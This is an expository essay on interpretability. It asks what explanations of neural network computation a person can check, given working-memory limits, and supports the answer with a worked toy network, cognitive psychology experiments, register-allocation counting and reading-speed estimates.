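# What human-checkable explanations of neural network computation can contain

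## What does it mean for a person to check an explanation of a network's computation?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few fixed rules. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set automatically by a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are networks with billions of weights. Engineers can read out every weight and every intermediate result, but they usually still can't say why a model gave a particular answer. The field of interpretability tries to find the reasons. Its mechanistic branch looks for them in the intermediate results, while other branches work from inputs and outputs.

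In this field, an explanation is a description of how a network produces its behaviour that lets a reader derive claims about that behaviour. The checker is the person who finds out whether the description is right, with or without the help of software. An explanation is human-checkable if the checker can verify each step, and the conclusion drawn from them, within a stated time.

### A network small enough to run by hand

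A forward pass is one run of a network on one input. The network's basic unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed rule to the result. A common rule, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input.

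Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and three neurons, all with ReLU and a bias of zero. Neuron P has weights 1 and −1 on the inputs. Neuron Q has weights −1 and 1. Neuron R, the output, has weight 1 on P and weight 1 on Q. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5:

1. P: (1 × 3) + (−1 × 5) = −2, which ReLU turns into 0.
2. Q: (−1 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 2, which stays 2.
3. R: (1 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 2. The output is 2.

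These lines are a complete trace, an ordered list of every intermediate step the network takes from one input to its output. Anyone who can subtract can check it in seconds.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a long list of numbers for each. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running record at each token position which every later component reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as two additions, where *h* is the residual stream:

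*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value the head copies to the first token's position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons like P and Q that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

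Every component only adds to the stream, so if we ignore a rescaling step between components, the stream at any depth is the starting list plus the sum of everything components have written so far. This is why researchers can ask what one head contributed. But the contributions aren't independent, because each component computes its own from everything that earlier components wrote.

### Features and circuits

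In the three-neuron network, each neuron has a plain meaning. P, for instance, is the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*. In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for a recognisable property of the input. Barez and colleagues require both that a feature's activation predicts the presence of the property and that raising or suppressing the activation changes the behaviour that goes with it. A feature that meets both requirements may still not be the model's only representation of the property. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may well represent refusal in other places too.

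A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability, which they define by a dataset of similar queries, and others look for the circuit behind the answer to a single query. In both cases the circuit is a list of parts, unlike a trace, which is a list of events. In the small network, P, Q, R and the connections between them are the circuit for its only task, and the three numbered lines are the trace of one run.

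### Four pairs that are easy to run together

**Local and global explanations.** "The output is 2 because *b* exceeds *a* by 2, and Q passes that on" explains a single run, while "The output is always the distance between *a* and *b*" explains the whole network. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls these local and global interpretability, and suggests that someone refused a loan needs the local kind while a scientist looking for general patterns needs the global kind. Traces of individual runs cannot establish the claim about distance, since there are infinitely many inputs, but a short argument can. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, P gives *a* − *b* and Q gives 0. Otherwise, P gives 0 and Q gives *b* − *a*. R adds the two values, so the output is the distance in both cases.

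Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of that prediction.

An explanation can match a network's outputs on every input and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Suppose someone explains the small network by writing that it squares *a* − *b* and takes the square root. That gives the right output on every input, but nothing in the network squares anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which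 also requires matching intermediate steps. This explanation would have only the first. The error is harmless here because the outputs agree everywhere. With a large network, a checker knows only that they agree on the inputs somebody tried, and the network's outputs on other inputs depend on its actual mechanism.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an approximation that uses race can reproduce most of the model's predictions. A reader of that approximation would wrongly conclude that the model itself uses race.

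How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how useful it is. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's outputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with a language model as the reader. This model had to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, with or without an explanation of their first answer. Explanations that quoted the most influential sentence in a fixed template raised the rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another language model reworded the selected evidence into fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points.

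Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all. Someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and someone who does not understand it can only report how convincing the explanation sounds. This argument would rule out all human checking if taken literally. I take it to rule out only checks made by reading the explanation, because a person with tools can also compare a claimed intermediate value with the recorded activation, or overwrite an activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts (an ablation test). These checks rely on measurement, so the explanation has to contain claims definite enough to measure.

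**Completeness and correctness.** *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeats an older courtroom wording of the distinction, in which soundness is "nothing but the truth" and completeness is "the whole truth". "On the input 3 and 5, P gives 0" is correct but covers only one of the three steps. "The output is *b* − *a*" covers every input but is wrong whenever *a* is larger. In research on large models, explanations more often turn out to be correct but incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may show that one MLP retrieves facts about Paris without finding the other routes by which the model reaches the same answer. It is then hard to tell whether that MLP would be enough by itself.

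**Understanding and verifying.** To check an explanation, a reader has to verify that its steps are correct and see that the conclusion follows from them. Someone can verify the three lines of arithmetic without noticing that the network measures a distance, or understand the claim that it measures a distance without having any evidence for it. Shortening an explanation is not enough to make it understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

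### Simulatability and the three checking tasks

The older standard applies to the model itself. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human capacity is limited enough that the vagueness spans only several orders of magnitude. By this standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a sufficiently deep decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

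Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the length of one run. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had a thousand people run small models by hand, and used the number of operations in a run as a proxy for the work. One of their decision trees takes 17 operations on one input and 32 on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still ties simulatability to the cognitive load of tracing a decision path.

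The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* makes a good objection to requiring that a person be able to run the model. No system that outperforms people could meet that requirement. Monte Carlo tree search, which picks moves in a game by trying out many continuations, would fail even though programmers understand it perfectly well. The post instead proposes "theory simulatability", which requires that someone who has studied the algorithm for a few hours can operate it without the source material, using a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Nobody could pass this test by memorising weights. Strong systems can qualify because there is no time limit on running the algorithm. Human-checkability keeps a time limit but applies it to checking the explanation instead of running the network.

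Experimenters can measure whether people can use an explanation within the limit. Lage and colleagues set people three tasks, using invented rules about aliens' diets and medicines so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The same tasks work for the small network if the reader has only the explanation "the output is the distance between *a* and *b*".

| Task | What the reader has to do | Example |
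|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the output for an input | 7 and 4: the output is 3 |
| Verification | Confirm or reject a stated output | 7 and 4, stated output 4: reject |
| Counterfactual judgement | Work out what changes if an input changes | 7 and 4, but *b* becomes 5: the output falls to 2 |

Verification can take much less work than simulation. A reader can reject a stated distance of −1 without subtracting anything, because distances are never negative. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a harder version of the counterfactual task, in which the reader works backwards from a desired output to what would have to change to produce it.

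It is often unclear what a reader may infer from an explanation in ordinary language. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes annotators who had to predict a model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from an explanation that mentioned the human lifespan. Some took the explanation to imply a general rule about comparing lifespans. Others objected that it did not mention turtles or sharks. The paper therefore treats simulation as logical entailment. The reader predicts an output only where the explanation entails one, and simulation precision is the share of those predictions that match the model's output.

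A good score on these tasks is still weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and Roth found that the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama, raised the success rate in predicting Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also raised the rate for other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage, which any competent model would use, and the rest from information about Llama.

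### What checking costs the reader

A person checking any explanation faces limits on the total number of steps they can get through, the number of items they can keep in mind at once, and the time they can spend. The items needed at once must fit into working memory, the small store in which a person keeps things available while reasoning with them.

Two explanations of equal length can differ greatly in how much a person must keep in mind at once. A person following a chain of a hundred neurons, each taking input only from the one before, has to remember one value at a time. If a single neuron takes input from a hundred others, she can still add up the hundred terms with a running total, but to explain why the total is positive she has to weigh the large terms against one another.

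Easing the demand on one budget can also increase the demand on another. Writing things down, for example, relieves memory but takes time. Naming a recurring combination shortens the explanation and turns the combination into a chunk, a familiar unit that takes one place in working memory, but as Lage and colleagues observe, the reader then has one more idea to process. The best explanation can also depend on how much time the reader has, which may be very little for a decision at a hospital bedside and days for a scientist. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), faithful explanations and sparse ones (those that need fewer operations) worked equally well for simulation when people had time, but the sparse ones worked better under time pressure.

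### Why the weights are a faithful explanation that nobody can check

Rudin points out that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model. The weights and the rules of arithmetic together form a faithful and complete explanation, and each step in it is a multiplication or an addition that a schoolchild could verify.

Checking every step by hand would take one person too long. Even for a model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, producing one token at one multiplication a second would take more than two centuries. A large enough crowd could share the work, but the more serious problem is that they would confirm only that the model produces this token on this input, which anyone could learn by running it. They would still be unable to say what the model does on other inputs or to give a reason for the output in a sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi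 describe this as complete knowledge of every part without an understanding of the system.

Rudin recommends using models that are simple from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her case is strong for tabular data with meaningful columns. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Raw text has no such columns, and her advice is much harder to follow for a language model.

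The remaining explanations are shorter than the network, so they must leave something out. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and Rudin concludes that a reader who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no grounds to trust the explanation in any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that strict faithfulness is out of reach and ask for degrees of faithfulness, stated separately for particular tasks and regions of the input space. This answers Rudin only where someone can establish those regions, so that the checker knows which inputs the explanation should hold for.

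## How much can a person hold in mind while following a computation?

A person who adds 47 and 38 in her head gets 15 from the units, then has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while she adds the tens. Someone following an explanation of a network also has to remember earlier results, because later steps use them. Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to measure how much people can hold in mind at once. Most of their estimates lie between three and seven items, and they differ partly because researchers count different things.

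### Seven items or four chunks

The best-known estimate comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven". Miller noticed that people can immediately recall about seven chunks and can tell apart about six or seven categories when they judge one stimulus at a time. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) points out that Miller was cautious about whether the match was more than a coincidence.

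In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments, with verbal and non-verbal material, and concluded that adults can hold about four chunks in mind on average. Juan Pascual-Leone argued that four was too low, because someone doing a memory task has to keep a procedure active as well as the material, and Cowan had counted only the material. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tasks gave people time to rehearse or group what they saw, which would inflate the count.

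Morra and colleagues tested both explanations, using one task from each side. In the visual array task, which supports the figure of four, participants see a set of coloured squares for about a tenth of a second. After a blank screen the squares return with one of them circled, and participants say whether its colour has changed. Suppose a participant remembers *k* of the *N* squares and guesses about the others, answering "changed" with probability *g*. Then:

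- her rate of detecting real changes is *h* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*
- her rate of recognising unchanged squares is *c* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)(1 − *g*)

Adding *h* and *c* cancels the effect of guessing and leaves 1 + *k*/*N*, so Cowan's formula is *k* = *N*(*h* + *c* − 1). Someone who sees eight squares and is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds of trial has a capacity of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4.

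In Pascual-Leone's task, participants first learn which key goes with each of nine visual features, such as red or a dashed outline, until they make no mistakes. They then see a figure with two to eight of these features and press the key for every feature they notice. The estimate of capacity is less direct here. Pascual-Leone assumes that a person has *k* units of attention, which land on the features at random, sometimes several on the same one, and that someone given five seconds to look will look *k* times.

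The estimate hardly changed with viewing time. If it had, that second assumption would be a weak point. In three experiments with 60 adults in all, the average was 6.6 with a five-second view. With very brief views it was 6.9, after the researchers reduced the assumed number of looks to one, two or three, depending on how they showed the figure.

The array task gave different results. For the table below, Morra and colleagues used a refined version of Cowan's formula that also allows for lapses of attention.

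| Participants | Squares, brief view | Squares, five seconds | Features, five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 adults | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 24 fifteen-year-olds | 4.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Cowan's formula gave 4.2 for both groups with the brief view, so Cowan was right that extra time inflates the count for squares. Several adults said afterwards that they had used the five seconds to name colours that occurred more than once, or to turn neighbouring squares into national flags, such as blue, white and red for France.

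The table also shows a gap of about one unit between the features task and the brief squares task. Morra and colleagues suggest that Pascual-Leone was right about this part, and that one unit in the squares task goes to a procedure, perhaps silently rehearsing where the squares were. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the procedure by subtraction and did not vary it. The adult gap also grew to two units when they fixed the rate of lapses at an assumed value, though the teenagers' data, which allowed a better estimate of lapses, fitted a gap of one. If they are right, a person checking an explanation can hold slightly less of it than her total capacity, because she also has to remember what she is doing with it.

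These figures are averages, and the adults' capacities in the features task had a standard deviation of about one and a half units. Some researchers think people spread their attention over everything they see, rather than filling a fixed number of places in memory, and remember each thing less precisely as the number of things grows.

### How many things a person can relate at once

Remembering four colours is easier than reasoning about four quantities that depend on one another. In Graeme Halford's theory of relational complexity, the complexity of a decision is therefore the number of variables a person has to relate to make it. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) gives examples in which each variable is a slot to fill. "Fido is a dog" has one slot, "an elephant is larger than a mouse" has two, 2 + 3 = 5 has three, and the proportion 2 is to 3 as 6 is to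 9 has four. Young adults can relate four variables on average.

The limit rises with age. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015) write in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* that most two-year-olds can relate two things and most five-year-olds three. They note that the adult limit of four resembles Cowan's and suggest that the same restriction may cause both. Their own data, from nearly 800 young twins and siblings, are consistent with a partial overlap, since scores on relational tasks correlated at 0.48 with working memory scores and 0.61 with reasoning scores.

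In Halford's theory, the difficulty of a task depends much more on its hardest step than on the number of steps. Andrews and colleagues applied this to a puzzle in which people move coloured discs between poles to reach a target arrangement. To move a white disc with nothing in the way, a person has to consider only the disc and its destination. If a yellow disc lies on top, they also have to consider a temporary place for it in the same decision. The number of things people had to consider at once was a good guide to how hard they found the puzzles. But puzzles with more to consider at once also tended to need more moves and more looking ahead, so this study does not show that the hardest step matters more than the number of steps.

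A relation also requires a person to remember which thing goes in which slot. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) argues that the limit on working memory is a limit on remembering such bindings. A binding is a temporary link between an item and its place or partner, such as between a word and its position in a list. In two experiments with 20 students each, participants saw two, four, six or eight words, one after another, in a row of frames. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and they had to pick the word that had been there. The options included the right word and, in most conditions, both other words from the list and new words.

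Students made more errors on longer lists, and nearly all the additional errors were choices of another word from the list. They seldom picked a word that had not been in the list, even when it was eight words long. Adding more list words to the options made the test harder, while adding new words made little difference. The results were similar when every list was drawn from the same sixteen words, which made every option familiar, though students made somewhat more mistakes about which words were in the list.

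Other memory tests do show people forgetting the items themselves as lists grow. When people recall a whole list in order, for example, they leave words out or produce words that were never in it. Oberauer attributes these errors to weak links that retrieve a blend of several words, which a person may then fail to recognise or mistake for a similar word. This is plausible, but his two experiments do not test it. He also accepts that long-term memory may be what preserves the items.

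*Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* connects this work to Halford's. To represent that a mountain is larger than a molehill, a person has to bind "mountain" to the slot for the larger thing and "molehill" to the slot for the smaller. Someone who loses the bindings still knows which two things were being compared, but not which is larger.

This matters because explanations of networks consist mostly of links between features. Suppose a reader learns that feature A strengthens B, B suppresses C, and D strengthens C. If people remember features the way they remember Oberauer's words, a little later she will probably remember that all four came up, but may well be unsure whether B or D suppressed C. She would then feel familiar with the explanation but be unable to predict what happens when someone switches off B.

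### Chunking and segmentation

People can handle much more than four things if they recode several of them as one familiar unit (chunking) or split a problem into parts and deal with one part at a time (segmentation). Lage and colleagues illustrate chunking with the string CIAFBINSA, which has nine letters but only three chunks for a reader who recognizes the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA.

Chen and Cowan tested whether a chunk takes up only one place in memory by teaching people pairs of words in advance. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, which reviews their work, describes two kinds of limit. When people had to recall words in strict order, they did about as well with four learned pairs as with eight single words, so the limit depended on the number of words. When order did not matter, they did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, so the limit depended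 on the number of chunks. In a later study, Chen and Cowan prevented people from silently repeating the words, and people recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs.

Chunking makes the relations inside a chunk unavailable, which matters to anyone checking a computation. Andrews and colleagues give the example of velocity, which is defined as distance divided by time and so relates three variables. A driver who reads her speed from a dial has recoded it as one quantity, which takes up one place in mind. While she thinks of it this way, she cannot work out how the speed would change if the distance doubled or the time halved. To do that, she has to return to the definition and relate all three variables again.

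The single quantity is enough for a reader who only needs to know that a high velocity triggers the next step, but a reader checking whether the velocity is correct needs the distance and the time. Andrews and colleagues expect people to use the simplest representation that is good enough for the task, and to build a more complex one only when it fails. If so, a reader may keep using a summary without examining the quantities behind it unless the explanation requires her to.

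With segmentation, the parts stay visible but the reader considers fewer of them at once. For example, to see directly that the network with neurons P, Q and R always outputs the distance between *a* and *b*, a reader has to understand how P and Q both depend on the two inputs, which means relating four variables at once. The argument by cases is easier because either P or Q is zero in each case, so she only has to relate *a*, *b* and the other neuron.

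This works because the cases do not affect each other. If a result depends on how several quantities combine, a reader can still calculate it piece by piece on paper, but she may have to keep all the pieces in mind at once to understand the result.

### What happens when people check written rules

People in the memory experiments no longer had the material when they were tested. A person checking an explanation can usually look at it again, so her limits may slow her down instead of causing wrong answers. Lage and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy in six experiments, three about recipes for aliens and three about medicines for them, with 150 people recruited for each experiment. Under a typical rule, an alien wanted dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

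In each setting, one experiment varied the size of the rule set, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in the outcome of each line. Another introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each a combination of conditions that was either named and then referred to by name, or written out in full wherever it occurred. A third varied how often the same condition appeared. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

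| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both recipes and medicines. Repetition had no significant effect in either setting. The paper's text reports a significant effect of the number of lines only for recipes, but its results table shows one only for medicines.

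A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six more lines. Part of the difference arises because readers could skip most lines once they had found the one that applied, whereas Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that readers needed every concept to reach the answer.

Naming concepts hindered readers, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to help. Readers have to find a named concept's definition on one line and its use on another, while a written-out concept has everything in the same place. The researchers suggest that this searching may explain the result, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the difference.

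*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also found that names slowed people down, by 12 to 15 seconds. It asked people only to verify stated answers, recruited 100 for each experiment and kept 70 to 88 of them. Each additional line took them 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as long as in the later study. The direction of the effects seems fairly reliable, but their size in seconds depends heavily on the task and the design.

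Response time in the 2019 experiments also depended on the type of question. People were quickest at predicting an answer. Verifying a stated answer took 4 to 16 seconds longer, and judging the effect of a changed input took 9 to 21 seconds longer. The alien rules had no obvious shortcut for rejecting a wrong answer, and Lage and colleagues think people first worked out the answer themselves and then compared it with the stated one.

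None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments, but this does not show that people can keep ten lines or five new concepts in mind. The rules stayed on the screen, so participants could reread them, and the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with a time limit. The experiments thus measure how long people take to find and combine information they can see, which is close to what a checker does with a printed explanation. They do not measure how much of that information people can remember.

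The selection of participants also limits the result. Lage and colleagues kept only people who had answered a full set of practice questions correctly, which left 367 of the 900 recruits, with 52 to 70 in each experiment. They wanted to exclude people who were clicking through the questions for the money, and they acknowledge that this requirement probably raised the accuracy figures. It would also have excluded people who tried and failed. The results therefore describe readers who could already use such rules, and don't show how many people can learn to use them in a few minutes.

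In the earlier study, which had a weaker filter, length had some effect on accuracy. In the medicine setting, accuracy fell slightly with each additional line and rose slightly with each new concept. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and think more carefully.

### When a shorter explanation is less useful

Longer explanations can lead to errors when the reader has to combine everything in them. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people tried to predict the output of a model of house prices. They were less accurate when the explanation was longer, and also when they could not see how the model worked, even after seeing many examples. The result for the alien rules was probably different because one line in a list of rules can settle the answer, whereas several facts about a house can each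 change the price.

The shortest explanation isn't necessarily the best one. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative from a selection of its words. They could set the selection to between 10 and 50 per cent of the review. They showed only these words to 110 online workers, who had to guess whether the whole review was positive or negative. Other groups of workers saw the same number of words chosen at random.

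With 10 per cent of the words, the workers were right 61 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with random words (63 per cent). Adding more selected words helped, but the improvement levelled off at around 40 per cent of the review. Earlier work on the same reviews had mostly used 10 to 30 per cent.

One of their examples shows how a short selection can mislead. If a review calls a film *not* "life-affirming", a method that judges each word separately may keep the adjective and drop the "not". The reader can easily remember the remaining word but can't tell that the review negated it.

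Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the workers could succeed by working out what the reviewer thought, without learning anything about the model. The study shows that very short extracts leave out information people need, at least for film reviews, but it cannot show how many words a reader needs to understand why the model classified a review as it did.

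### What a trained reader can chunk

The examples of chunking above depend on what the reader already knows. Someone who has never seen the French flag has to remember three coloured squares, and someone who has never heard of the CIA has to remember three letters. Chen and Cowan's learned pairs show that practice can create chunks. Their results also suggest that practice does not increase the number of chunks a person can hold, since people still recalled about three however large the chunks were. On this evidence, an expert can hold about as many chunks as a novice, but the expert's chunks can be larger.

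The three-neuron network outputs ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*). To follow this, a novice may have to remember what ReLU does, apply it twice and work through the two cases. A reader who has seen the pattern before recognises it as the absolute difference between *a* and *b*, so she may have only one thing to remember. She can then use her remaining working memory to follow what the rest of a larger network does with that difference.

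The names in the alien experiments gave readers no such advantage. Each question was about a new alien with new rules, so nobody met the same definition often enough to get used to it. A reader who had just looked up a name still had to remember both the name and what it stood for, even though Lage and colleagues call these concepts "cognitive chunks". The slow responses to named concepts are therefore evidence about first encounters. They do not show that a specialist who has used a term for years would be better off with its definition written out each time. Lage and colleagues ask whether familiarity would change the effect.

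A label such as "Paris" for a feature of a language model is easy to remember because the reader already knows the word. But she associates the word with what she knows about the city, while the feature may respond to only some of this, or to other things as well. She is also less likely to notice that she needs a definition when the label is a familiar word than when it is an invented one.

Recognising a pattern can also hide an error. Suppose the output neuron R gave Q a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. The formula would look almost the same, and a trained reader might still read it as the absolute difference, even though the output would be too small whenever *b* is larger than *a*. A novice who works through both cases would find the mistake. Like the driver with her dial, the expert no longer sees the parts that make up the recoded quantity. To check the explanation, she has to go through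 the weights at least once before replacing them with the name.

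## How does limited working memory bound the length of an explanation?

Working memory limits how many items a reader can use at any one step of an explanation, but it does not directly limit the explanation's length. For example, a person can add up a column of a thousand numbers while remembering only a running total. The total length depends on how much time the reader has and how often she makes mistakes.

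### Counting the places a calculation needs

A computer processor faces a similar restriction because it does arithmetic on values in a few fast storage slots called registers. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) therefore has to order the steps of each calculation so that the registers suffice. *The Generation of Optimal Code for Arithmetic Expressions* (Sethi and Ullman, 1970) presents a method for finding the shortest sequence of instructions. *Generalizations of the Sethi-Ullman algorithm for register allocation* (Appel and Supowit, 1986) explains the counting rule behind it.

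The rule applies to a calculation drawn as a tree, in which every operation combines the results of two branches. Sethi and Ullman proved that it is always better to finish one branch before starting the other. Suppose the left branch needs *n* registers and the right branch needs *m*:

- If *n* is larger, the left branch should come first. Its result then takes up one register while the right branch uses *m*, so the whole calculation needs only *n*.
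- If *m* is larger, the right branch should come first, and the whole calculation needs *m*.
- If *n* and *m* are equal, the calculation needs *n* + 1, because one result has to wait while the other branch uses *n* registers.

The order of an explanation can change how much it demands of a reader's working memory, even if the steps stay the same. In 3 + (4 + 3) × (5 + 6), for example, each number takes one place in memory. Each sum in brackets needs two places, and the product needs three because the reader has to hold the first sum while working out the second. A reader who works out the product first and then adds the 3 never needs more than three places. A reader who goes from left to right needs four, because they also have to remember the 3 while working out the product.

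In a balanced tree, both branches of every operation need the same number of places in working memory, so each row of operations adds one. A tree with *h* rows has 2^*h* inputs and needs *h* + 1 places. Someone with four places, a common estimate of adult capacity, can therefore combine at most 8 inputs without notes. If they can add the inputs to a running total instead, they need only two places for any number of inputs. Regrouping like this works for addition, but not for a calculation in which each operation needs one particular pair of results.

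Computer scientists also study this limit as a pebble game. The player tries to reach the top of the tree with as few pebbles as possible, and may put a pebble on any input or on any operation whose two branches both carry pebbles. *Pebbling Arguments for Tree Evaluation* (2013) describes the pebbles as marking the values a program "knows" at that moment.

In one variant, the player can also place white pebbles, which stand for guesses that she has to justify later. This is closer to checking an explanation, because a checker can provisionally accept a stated result and verify it afterwards. *Pebbles and Branching Programs for Tree Evaluation* (2010) proves that a balanced tree with *l* levels, counting the inputs as a level, still needs at least *l*/2 + 1 pebbles, with *l*/2 rounded up. Four pebbles can therefore handle at most 32 inputs. Provisional acceptance helps, but the memory needed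 still grows with the depth of the tree.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Eight inputs is closer to a best case than to a prediction, because human memory is less reliable than a register, which keeps its value exactly until the program replaces it. People mix up which value belongs where, and they may need one place in memory for the procedure itself.

### What paper changes and what it does not

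When a processor runs out of registers, it copies a value to main memory and fetches it back later, which Appel and Supowit call spilling. A reader does the same when she writes down an intermediate result. With notes, she can work through a balanced tree of any depth while thinking only about the current operation. Having the inputs on a screen also helps a little. If she can add a number on the screen directly to one she has in mind, four places in working memory are enough for 16 inputs instead of 8.

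Writing results on paper also helps when a result is used more than once. The counting rule assumes that each result feeds into only one later operation, but in a transformer, something that a component wrote to the residual stream in layer 3 may still matter in layer 20. A reader can look it up if the explanation says where to find it.

Writing things down does not help when a single step requires the reader to hold more items in mind at once than working memory allows. Spilling register values to memory fails in the same situation, but Appel and Supowit consider it "highly unlikely" that a machine would have an operation requiring more registers than it has. Engineers design a machine's instructions and registers together, but nobody designs a trained network to suit a reader, and one neuron can have thousands of inputs that partly cancel out. Splitting such a step helps only if the parts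 do not affect each other, as in the argument by cases.

### Seventeen levels of summaries

Suppose an author decides that no step may involve more than four items. For a model with 7 billion weights, she could put the weights into groups of four, write a one-line summary of each group, put the summaries into groups of four, and continue until a single summary is left. Sixteen levels can cover about 4.3 billion weights and seventeen can cover about 17 billion, so she needs seventeen. A reader who starts at the top and opens one item at each level reaches an individual weight after reading 17 summaries, which takes about three minutes at ten seconds each.

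Mathematical proofs have a similar layout in principle. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes how a reader can ask why any step holds, and the author can insert further steps, and steps within those, until they reach the axioms.

The whole tree contains 7 billion × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) summaries, or about 2.3 billion. Reading them all at one second each, without sleep, would take 74 years. Groups of ten would reduce this to about 25 years, but each step would then involve more items than most people can relate at once.

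The reader who followed one path has seen that each summary she opened fits the items directly below it. But at nearly every level she left three other summaries unopened, which together cover almost the entire network. If any of these is false, the summary at the top may be false too.

The example also assumes that every group of four has a true one-line summary, but four arbitrary weights usually have no meaning as a group. A useful tree would have to group the weights that work together, and these may be scattered across many layers.

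### How much a person can read

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a theorem about the length of faithful explanations and compare some models with human capacities in an appendix. They start from an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with 4.6 characters per word. At seven bits per character, someone reading nonstop at this speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits and would take that person 14 years to read.

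Memorising the weights is even less feasible. The world record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, which Suzuki and Wang convert to at most 233 thousand bits. The model contains about 240,000 times as many bits.

The reading figure overestimates how fast people could read weights, because people read prose quickly partly by anticipating what comes next, and they cannot do that with weights. Checking is also much slower than reading. In the experiments with rules about aliens, each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer. At that rate, a person could check about 600 new concepts in an hour and 24,000 in a 40-hour week. This is a rough extrapolation from rule sets with at most five new concepts, but it gives an idea of how much one person can check.

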